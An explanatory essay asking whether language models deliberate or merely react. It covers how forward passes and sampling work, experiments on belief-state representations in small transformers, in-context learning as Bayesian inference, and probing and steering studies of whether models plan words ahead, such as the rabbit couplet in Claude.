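# Do language models deliberate when they predict, or only react to their input?

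## What would distinguish deliberate prediction from a mere reaction?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable each possible next word is, then adds one to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers train a large neural network to predict the next word of existing text, much of it from the public internet, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

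Some people describe a language model as a kind of reflex that turns text into numbers, with nothing in between that deserves to count as judgement. Others think predicting well takes something like deliberation, in which the model holds estimates, revises them as evidence comes in and weighs them against other possibilities before settling on one. Both descriptions are loose, and their defenders can argue for a long time without addressing each other's claims, so it helps to start with what the model does.

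### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

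In every layer, a mechanism called attention first brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "it" can encode which noun "it" refers to. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector that came in, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations.

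After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution, and the run through the layers that produces them is called a forward pass. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. They also point out that information in a forward pass flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A pass contains no loops and uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one.

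A separate and much simpler procedure then picks the token. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models* illustrate the options with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and produces "the capital of France". Sampling from the whole distribution sometimes picks one of the many improbable tokens, and the slides' example continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, which together hold, say, 90% of the probability. The program can also divide every score by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature makes the choice nearly greedy, and a high one makes it nearly random. The randomness comes from sampling, since the forward pass is deterministic apart from rounding differences in the hardware.

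In ordinary generation, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. If the model gave one word 55% and another 40%, the next pass receives only the chosen word, and the text doesn't show that the probabilities were close. *Stream of Belief* (2026) describes an experimental variant that instead feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by probability, so the alternatives can still influence the next pass.

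The text and a cache of activations persist from one token to the next. Attention needs two vectors, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token at every layer, and the software caches them because recomputing them for each new token would be slow. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that this cache contains nothing that could not be recomputed from the tokens, so it is not a private memory where a model could keep thoughts it has not written down. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic, and the residual stream is computed from the tokens. When the researchers removed the cache from six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and had each model generate 30 tokens greedily, every token was the same as with the cache.

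The text determines the model's internal state, but the activations can still affect later predictions. A ledger's running total is also determined by its entries, and the bookkeeper still uses it. Similarly, an estimate that the network forms at token 50 is available through attention when the model writes token 400.

The text also includes the model's own sampled words, so chance differences in early words can shift later estimates. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which line of reasoning the model had written.

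### Three things called prediction

"Prediction" can refer to three quantities here. The first is the next-token distribution, the model's probabilities for what text comes next. The second is an internal belief, an estimate inside the network about something the text does not show directly, such as whether a patient is ill. Researchers try to read internal beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The third is the stated forecast, such as the "70%" a model writes when asked for a probability.

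*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example of how a model's word probabilities can differ from the probability of what the words describe. Suppose that a model has read a patient's record and gives the phrase "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. If the record were worded slightly differently, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for urgent language is 0.60 both times. That total measures how likely the model is to use urgent language. To estimate the probability that the case is urgent, Dixon corrects the total against cases with known answers, which lowers it to 0.51 in this example. If the model prints "70%", that is a different number again, and it may be affected by rounding or by the way the model follows instructions. Dixon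 aims to estimate the probability that the evidence warrants, and does not claim to find the model's "true belief". An internal belief, if there is one, would be the network's own estimate of that probability.

Researchers therefore have to choose how to measure a model's confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) measures it in two ways for each forecast. In one, the model rates the likelihood of the event on a scale from 1 to 10. The other averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. This average is easy to compute, but it partly reflects how predictable the wording was, so a fluent answer can score well even when the forecast is uncertain.

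For the best models, these distinctions matter less in practice than one might fear. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each case, some asking for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For highly capable models, this number ranked the answers correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single plainly stated probability had over 90% of that predictive power. In weak models, the stated probability was much worse at predicting what the model would later choose. These behavioural results make an internal estimate more plausible, but they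 don't locate one inside the model.

An estimate of a hidden fact should also move by a definite amount when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, and a test is positive for 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, a positive result should raise the estimate to about 43%. Staying at 20% or jumping to 90% would be wrong.

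### Deliberation and reaction

A system could meet that standard without deliberating, so deliberation needs its own definition. In 2022 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut proposed one that makes no reference to consciousness or understanding. In his definition, a system deliberates when it proposes one or more candidates, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and acts on the outcome. A reaction is the limiting case with exactly one candidate, so there is no other candidate to promote it over.

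Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* applies the scheme to a wide range of systems. A thermostat reacts, and so does a single step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, because it computes one direction of improvement and takes it. Natural selection counts as deliberation because it generates many variants and promotes the fitter ones. Gradient descent can do as well as natural selection, or better, with one good proposal at a time, so good results alone don't show that a system deliberates.

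Sourbut calls the scheme speculative and admits that it feels somewhat vacuous. If it includes systems with only one candidate action, it fits everything, even a rock, whose only candidate is what a rock would do. The scheme is useful only where one can tell whether a system has several real candidates or just one.

The distinction is hard to apply to language models. Sourbut classes most generative systems as reactive because they put forward a single "idea". But he also allows that a program choosing among discrete options deliberates in a very basic way, and a language model spreads probability over tens of thousands of possible next tokens, from which the sampler picks one. On that reading, a model deliberates over every token. A more useful test considers what the candidates are. Weighing "the" against "a" is automatic and takes little computation. The interesting case is a model that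 weighs two answers, two explanations of the evidence, or two ways a sentence might end. In 2022 Sourbut thought it unclear whether any existing system had learned to deliberate without its designers building the procedure in. Someone who draws ten answers from a model and keeps the best has built a deliberative process, but the model in it is still reactive and a person does the judging.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) draws a related distinction between direct optimisation, which computes each answer afresh, and amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance. A chess program optimises directly when it searches the possible continuations from a new position for the best one. Amortised optimisation needs a lot of computation to learn the mapping, but little to apply it to each new problem. The term "amortised" comes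 from statistics. In Marino, Yue and Mandt's *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), a learned model replaces the separate calculation that each data point would otherwise need, which leaves an "amortisation gap" between the quick estimate and the best one available.

Millidge classes nearly all of modern machine learning as amortised optimisation, including the forward pass of a language model, and treats written step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation. He accepts that training could produce a direct optimiser inside one pass, but expects the fixed number of layers and the lack of loops to make a powerful one difficult to achieve. Some readers thought even this too confident. One replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, and that there are so many possible loop-free networks that some may work in unexpected ways. Experiments on the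 activations provide direct evidence on this disagreement.

### Why calling a model a function settles little

Describing a language model as only a function from input to output, or only a next-token predictor, does not show that it cannot deliberate, although this is a popular argument. The description is true, at least of the network before sampling adds randomness, but it is equally true of systems that plainly do deliberate.

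Some chess programs search ahead before choosing a move, and some do not. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish, a leading engine that searches, supplied some 15 billion evaluations of the possible moves. The trained transformer carries out no explicit search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Both programs can be described as functions from positions to moves, but that description omits the fact that Stockfish searches explicitly and the transformer does not.

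The same experiments show how to test for the difference. Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, combines a neural network with a search. Ruoss and colleagues entered it in a tournament against other programs with the search switched off, so that its network alone chose the move, and it scored 2292, about level with their own transformer's 2299. With 400 simulated continuations per move, it scored 2858. (These ratings come from play between programs and can't be compared with the Lichess figure.) The two versions were otherwise identical, so the gap of more than 500 points is strong evidence that the search improved its play.

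The transformer estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest estimate. In Sourbut's terms this is deliberation, with the legal moves as candidates, even though every estimate is amortised. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same, because a system can weigh several options while judging each one by trained reflex.

Critics commit what Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy" when they conclude that a system lacks a higher-level capacity just because it can be described in low-level terms. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it also produces harmony. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is a similar mistake to infer how a trained system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. In *LLMs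 are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber object that calling a model a next-token predictor leaves its particular abilities unexplained. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict the next token, but the first does well on questions about pitchers and badly on questions about eggs.

These replies remove a bad argument against the view that language models deliberate, but they don't show that the view is true. Impressive conversation doesn't show it either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult human being because its builders have stored a suitable reply to every possible remark. Most philosophers agree that such a machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent, however well it talked. Millière and Buckner suggest taking Blockhead as the null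 hypothesis about language models and seeing whether the evidence can refute it. That approach seems right for deliberation too, because whether a model deliberates depends on what happens between input and output, so we have to examine its internal processing.

### Four marks that experiments can test

Four features together would justify calling a prediction deliberate, and researchers can test for each one separately.

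The first criterion is representation, meaning that something in the activations carries the estimate. Researchers usually test for this with probes, which can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing a probe that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. It did well on plain sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when they added negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probe had found something that correlated with truth in the original examples but not elsewhere.

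A deliberate predictor should also update its estimate when the evidence changes, in the right direction and by close to the amount that Bayes' rule requires, and keep the estimate the same when only the wording changes. In tests on two models, Dixon's method for recovering probabilities from phrases largely held up under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still affected the results, which it should not do when the evidence is the same. Representation and updating together amount to good estimation, but not to deliberation. A phone's navigation software, for example, uses a version of Bayes' rule to correct its estimate of the phone's position with each satellite signal, but we would not normally say that it deliberates.

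To deliberate, a model has to consider more than one candidate answer, explanation or continuation, at once or in turn, and give them some weighting. The candidates have to be more substantial than rival next tokens. This is probably the hardest mark of deliberation to establish, because finding the winning candidate with a probe gives little evidence about whether the model considered any others.

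The last mark of deliberation is that the weighing changes the output. A model might list the pros and cons of two answers after it has already settled on one, in which case the list would have no effect on its choice. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering the relevant activations during a run and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does something similar with the internal features that represent a word still to come.

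Herrmann and Levinstein set similar conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Their "use" corresponds closely to influence here, and their other three conditions specify more precisely what representation and updating require. None of their conditions corresponds to alternatives, which is reasonable because a person can believe that Paris is in France without having weighed it against anything. They treat their conditions as matters of degree, as the four here are, and a model may meet all four strongly on one kind of task and hardly at all on another.

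A system can have all four marks without starting anything by itself. Leela Chess Zero weighs hundreds of continuations when it is given a position and does nothing otherwise. A language model could likewise deliberate thoroughly whenever someone sends it a prompt and be inactive in between. Whether models are ever spontaneous is therefore a separate question that needs different evidence.

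## Does predicting the next word make a model track hidden probabilities?

Training rewards a language model only for the probabilities it gives to the next token. But the next token often depends on something the text doesn't state, such as whether a reviewer liked the film or which of two suspects is lying. To predict such text as well as possible, a model would need some estimate of the hidden fact.

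### A coin with a hidden state

Suppose a machine tosses a coin that has two hidden states. In state A the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. Between tosses, the state switches with probability 0.1. An observer knows these rules but sees only heads and tails, and must work out the probability of heads on the next toss.

The observer starts at even odds and sees a head. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state A rises to

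0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The state may switch before the next toss, which lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of another head is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the second toss is heads, the same steps give a probability of 0.835 for state A and 0.701 for heads on the third toss. If the second toss is tails, they give 0.433 and 0.460.

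The probabilities of states A and B make up the observer's belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything seen so far. An observer who has the figure 0.74 can forget the tosses that led to it and still predict as well as someone who remembers them all. A cruder summary, such as a count of heads, loses information needed for prediction. The count is the same for a head followed by a tail as for a tail followed by a head, but the next toss lands heads with probability 0.460 in one case and 0.540 in the other.

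The coin is limited as a test for neural networks because the probability of heads is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of state A, so each can be calculated from the other. Finding the belief state inside a network that predicts this coin would reveal little more than the network's output in another form. A convincing test needs a process in which different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol.

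### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated their data with hidden Markov models, which work much like the coin. A process moves among hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible token at each move.

One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each state emits its own favourite letter about 77% of the time, and the process stays where it is 90% of the time. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where the corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete ignorance. When a letter x arrives, the point moves according to

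η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of making each move between states and producing the letter x. The denominator, in which 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each letter squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted region of itself. Repeating this for every sequence of letters produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts this intricate shape before anyone trains a network, and a network would be very unlikely to match it by luck.

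The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states. They then ran every possible sequence of up to ten letters through it and recorded the activations. They used linear regression to estimate each hidden state's probability as a fixed weighted sum of the 64 numbers. The estimates formed the fractal when plotted.

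A regression with 64 inputs can fit meaningless patterns, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent early in training and emerged gradually, becoming more accurate as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the letters, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

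Mess3 shares the coin's drawback, because its next-letter probabilities largely reveal the belief. A process called RRXOR avoids this. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who knows that a new group of three has just begun, and has seen its first bit, can be in one of two belief states. If the first bit was 0, the next two bits will match, and if it was 1, they will differ. That is the only difference between the two states' predictions for those bits, because each bit, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both states.

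An observer who has to work out where the groups begin passes through 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states and compared them with the distances between the true belief states, which gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. Comparing them with the distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. These distinctions were spread over several layers, and the researchers recovered them only by combining the activations of all those layers. The last layer doesn't need to keep them because it is used only to produce the next-token distribution.

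A recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token and can't look back, would have to keep such distinctions in order to predict perfectly. A transformer can look back at the earlier bits through attention, so the theory made this result likely but didn't guarantee it. The beliefs also didn't have to be readable by a linear readout, which is a weighted sum. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly, and a linear readout did not recover the beliefs. The readable beliefs in the trained transformer are therefore a result of training, and don't follow from the mathematics of prediction alone.

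### How one layer computes a belief

Exact updating is recursive, since each new belief is computed from the previous one. A forward pass has no loops, so a transformer must reach the same answer some other way. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how by studying single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3.

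They found that attention handles each earlier letter separately. Each letter contributes the correction it would justify as the only evidence, and that correction shrinks by a fixed factor with each step back in the sequence. Attention adds all the corrections to the starting belief at once.

The same arithmetic applies to the coin, with a factor of 0.8. The latest head adds 0.24 to the probability of state A on the next toss, a head one toss earlier adds 0.192, and one before that adds 0.154. Adding these corrections gives exactly the right total after one head, 0.74, but overcounts the evidence when several tosses point the same way. After two heads the total is 0.932, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.835. After three it is 1.086, which is too high to be a probability, and the correct figure is 0.862.

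In the trained transformers, the small network that follows attention turns these sums into something close to the correct beliefs. The activations between attention and this network formed a different fractal, which matched the additive formula well over the middle range of settings the researchers tried. The activations after the network matched the Bayesian fractal.

The formula also led to a prediction about the network's design. If the hidden state rarely stays the same from one step to the next, the corrections have to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. A layer with one attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) should fail where a layer with two succeeds. Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head models did predict worse, and that two-head models split the positive and negative corrections between the heads. This is much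 better evidence about the mechanism than a successful readout alone, though it covers only one layer and one family of processes.

### From toy data towards language models

The 2024 networks dealt with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Natural text involves so many hidden facts that no network could give each combination of them its own probability.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found one way around this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged each set of five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so that nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. In the trained transformers, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in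 activations, and each process had its own roughly perpendicular set of directions. This happened even when the transformers had more than enough dimensions to track every combination.

Tracking each process separately loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and separate estimates discard useful information. The networks still learned the ten-dimensional version first, within a few hundred training steps. They kept it under light noise and added dimensions only later under heavy noise. Transformers thus seem biased towards a convenient approximation of the Bayesian answer that treats linked processes as independent. Recurrent networks showed the same bias, but less cleanly.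 The researchers think it plausible that large models do this too, but they tested only small networks on synthetic data.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, write ordinary text while he added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each token. A hidden variable chose the direction, keeping the same one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbour on a ring of eight. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on 400,000 of these documents. An ideal observer who knew Gemma's probabilities under all eight directions would identify the current direction for 76% of tokens. A linear readout from the new model identified it for 58%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

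In one control, he trained another model on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions at random. That model had no ring to learn, yet it reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore comes from recognising the active direction in the last several tokens, and only about 0.08 of the R² seems to come from having learned how the hidden variable moves. This small gap looks real, because it vanished in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring can't help.

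Researchers trained all of these networks for the purpose. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead studied Llama 3.2 1B, a language model that Meta had trained on ordinary data. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its next-token distribution closely followed the curve, with the right average and spread. The distribution was a smooth bell shape even when the prompt contained too few numbers to show one. As the average or spread changed, the model's activations moved along smooth curved paths. Sarfati and colleagues found similar curves in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

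Sarfati and colleagues then switched the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's average quickly followed. Its spread widened at first, as expected when an estimate is uncertain, and took about 300 tokens to settle. They compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from a single unchanging curve. That observer averages all the numbers, so after 300 from the new curve it would still put the average near 392. Llama adapted far faster, so they concluded that it does not behave like that observer.

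The mismatch is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it may seem, because an observer who thinks the source might change, as with the coin, should also discount old evidence and adapt quickly. When the researchers switched the source back and forth repeatedly, the model responded faster to later switches, which fits an observer who is learning that switches happen. But Bayesian updating is hard to test for, because an ideal observer with suitable assumptions can fit many patterns. The experiment also used only numbers, and it is hard to say what the correct posterior (the belief after seeing the evidence) would be for an ordinary paragraph.

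### Learning from examples as inference

The idea that language models infer something hidden is older than these experiments. It became prominent as an explanation of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish".

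Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that documents tend to stick to a pattern. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. They called such a pattern a concept, and wrote the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

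The sum is over all concepts (the original uses an integral, because concepts may vary continuously). The concept corresponds to the coin's hidden state, except that it never switches. As examples accumulate, the probability of the right concept approaches one, and the other concepts' contributions to the average approach zero.

The proof is difficult because prompts don't look like documents. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. They assumed that every document comes from a hidden Markov model, that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data, and that the language model exactly reproduces the probabilities of its training text. According to the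 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), this was the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, and later work relaxed some of the assumptions.

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption of an exact fit. If a model's outputs equal the true conditional probabilities, they agree with Bayesian inference however the model computes them. Blockhead, the machine with a stored reply to every remark, would satisfy the theorem if its builders had stored the right probabilities. The proof describes the best answer to a prompt but doesn't show how a network finds it.

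The paper's experiments used transformers and recurrent networks trained on synthetic text with five concepts, and in-context learning appeared much as the theory predicted. Accuracy improved with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used a concept absent from it. Yet reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although an observer who knew that the examples were independent would ignore their order. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training distribution equally well but scored 81% and 85% on the in-context task. A theory based only on the training distribution can't explain that difference.

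### Next-token models and whole-sequence models

The belief states discussed so far summarise the past. As for the future, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that predicting one token at a time does not require a model to be short-sighted. Their result counters the argument that a next-token model must be short-sighted because it never considers a response as a whole.

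An energy-based model scores each complete response and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Suppose only four responses are possible, "yes, definitely", "yes, sometimes", "no, never" and "no, rarely", and the exponentials of their scores are 8, 1, 3 and 3. The two that begin with "yes" make up 9 of the total of 15. A next-token model with the same distribution must therefore give "yes" a probability of 60% as its first word, a figure that already takes every possible ending into account.

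In general, the next-token model's score q for adding token y to the text s is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole response, and V is the logarithm of the total weight of everything that could follow it. (A token that ends the response has no V.) Blondel and colleagues proved that this formula pairs every such scoring of whole responses with exactly one next-token scoring, and that both kinds of model can reach the same lowest training loss. They used the result to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who had argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to failures of planning. If the best possible next-token model looks ahead, such failures must come from not reaching it.

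The theorem assumes that the model can represent any function, like a table with an entry for every context, and that training finds the best one. Real training falls far short of this. The number of steps needed to convert whole-sequence scores directly into next-token scores grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, too many to sum over, so a trained network would have to approximate V from the preceding text alone. The paper acknowledges that its equivalence leaves out approximation and training errors, and it reports checks on models small enough for exact sums. The equivalence removes an argument that lookahead is impossible, but experiments on planned words are needed to determine whether a trained model does look ahead.

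### A learned formula or a weighing of hypotheses

All these findings are compatible with a purely reactive network that learned during training to map each history to the right posterior and simply applies that mapping. In Millidge's terms, this is amortised inference. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. Their test on the remaining 80% of the data doesn't settle the question either, because they held those sequences back from the regression, not from the network's training. Mess3 has only 59,049 sequences of ten letters, and the network had probably seen most of them during training.

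The one-layer circuit that Piotrowski and colleagues found is more compact than a memorised table, since a single rule covers every sequence. At each position, it recomputes the belief from the letters themselves, without using the belief it computed one letter earlier. It adds up corrections and applies a nonlinear function to the total to produce the probabilities, with no stage at which one hypothesis competes with another. Deeper networks could work differently, because their later layers can use attention to read estimates formed at earlier tokens, but nobody has yet traced such a process in a large model on ordinary text.

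Representation, the first of the four marks of deliberate prediction, is well established in small networks and in Llama's handling of numbers, and partly established for the variable that Jerpelea planted in text. The small networks also come close to updating as Bayes' rule requires, although their tendency to use separate estimates shows that they can rely on an approximation. Coherence tests on large models are a harder test of updating.

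It is less clear whether the network considers alternatives. A belief state gives a weight to every hidden state, including those that later evidence will rule out. In RRXOR, the hidden states stand for different futures, so the weights cover more than the possible next tokens. This counts as weighting several explanations at once, but only in the thin sense that the searchless chess transformer weighs its legal moves. It isn't evidence that the network generates explanations or compares them, and a reader who thinks deliberation requires this can fairly call the whole process a reaction.

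The evidence is thinnest for influence, meaning that the weighing changes the output. A readout shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by changing Llama's activations. When they moved the activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700, the resulting distributions were much too wide at the halfway point. Moving them along the curved path kept the spread about right, which suggests that the model encodes its estimate along that curve. But they made the change in the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so some effect was almost certain. A more demanding experiment would alter the estimate at an early token and check whether predictions many tokens later shift by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

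## Does a model plan ahead before it writes the next word?

A poet writing the second line of a rhyming couplet can pick the rhyme first and build the line toward it, or start writing and look for a rhyme near the end. The finished couplet doesn't always reveal which method she used. The same is true of a couplet written by a language model, so researchers look for planned words in the model's activations. A planned word would also be an internal estimate that affects what the model writes many tokens later, which the belief-state experiments did not provide.

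### Reading later words from the activations

The early studies tried to decode a model's later tokens from its current activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to predict the tokens two or more positions later. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time.

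*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons activations could contain information about later tokens, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only for predicting later tokens, possibly making its next prediction less accurate. Breadcrumbs are computations that help predict the next token and happen to help with later ones too. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and most words after it.

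To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, researchers trained some models "myopically", so that training never adjusted the computation at one token to help predict later ones. A model that relies on pre-caching should do much worse when trained this way. Transformers clearly pre-cached on a synthetic task designed to reward pre-caching. On ordinary text, the results were more consistent with breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

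In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to predict traits of a model's whole response from its activations on the prompt, before it had written anything. They used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted how long an answer would be, how many steps a maths solution would take and which of four animals a story would feature, all much better than chance. They also predicted the model's choice in a multiple-choice question, even though the prompt told the model to explain its reasoning first. When asked to estimate the length or name the animal in advance, the models did far worse than the probes.

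Telling the model to explain first rules out one kind of shortcut. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe can distinguish "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language. Other shortcuts remain. A request for a travel itinerary usually gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of Peru, so a probe that detects the type of request can predict the length even if the model has planned nothing. Dong and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether these activations cause the traits they predict.

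Language models seem to hold little information about specific words far ahead when they write ordinary prose. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue 1,200 passages of general text and trained probes to predict upcoming tokens. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen argue that predicting a model's later output with a probe does not show that the model planned it. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens in advance, but counting requires no plan because each number follows from the one before. They therefore define latent planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write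 it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

They illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

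### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known causal evidence comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce part of Claude's processing using 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to a single recognisable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers used the second network to trace which features seemed to affect which others, then tested their conclusions by changing activations in Claude itself.

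Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the rhyme, with sound and meaning combining to favour "rabbit" only when it reached the last word.

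When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons. This couplet therefore met both conditions for latent planning. The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" at each of several tokens in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

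The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line usually fit the word. For example, after a first line about moonlight, Claude wrote of "the meadow's verdant green" with the "green" feature added and of a lone white rabbit with the "rabbit" feature added.

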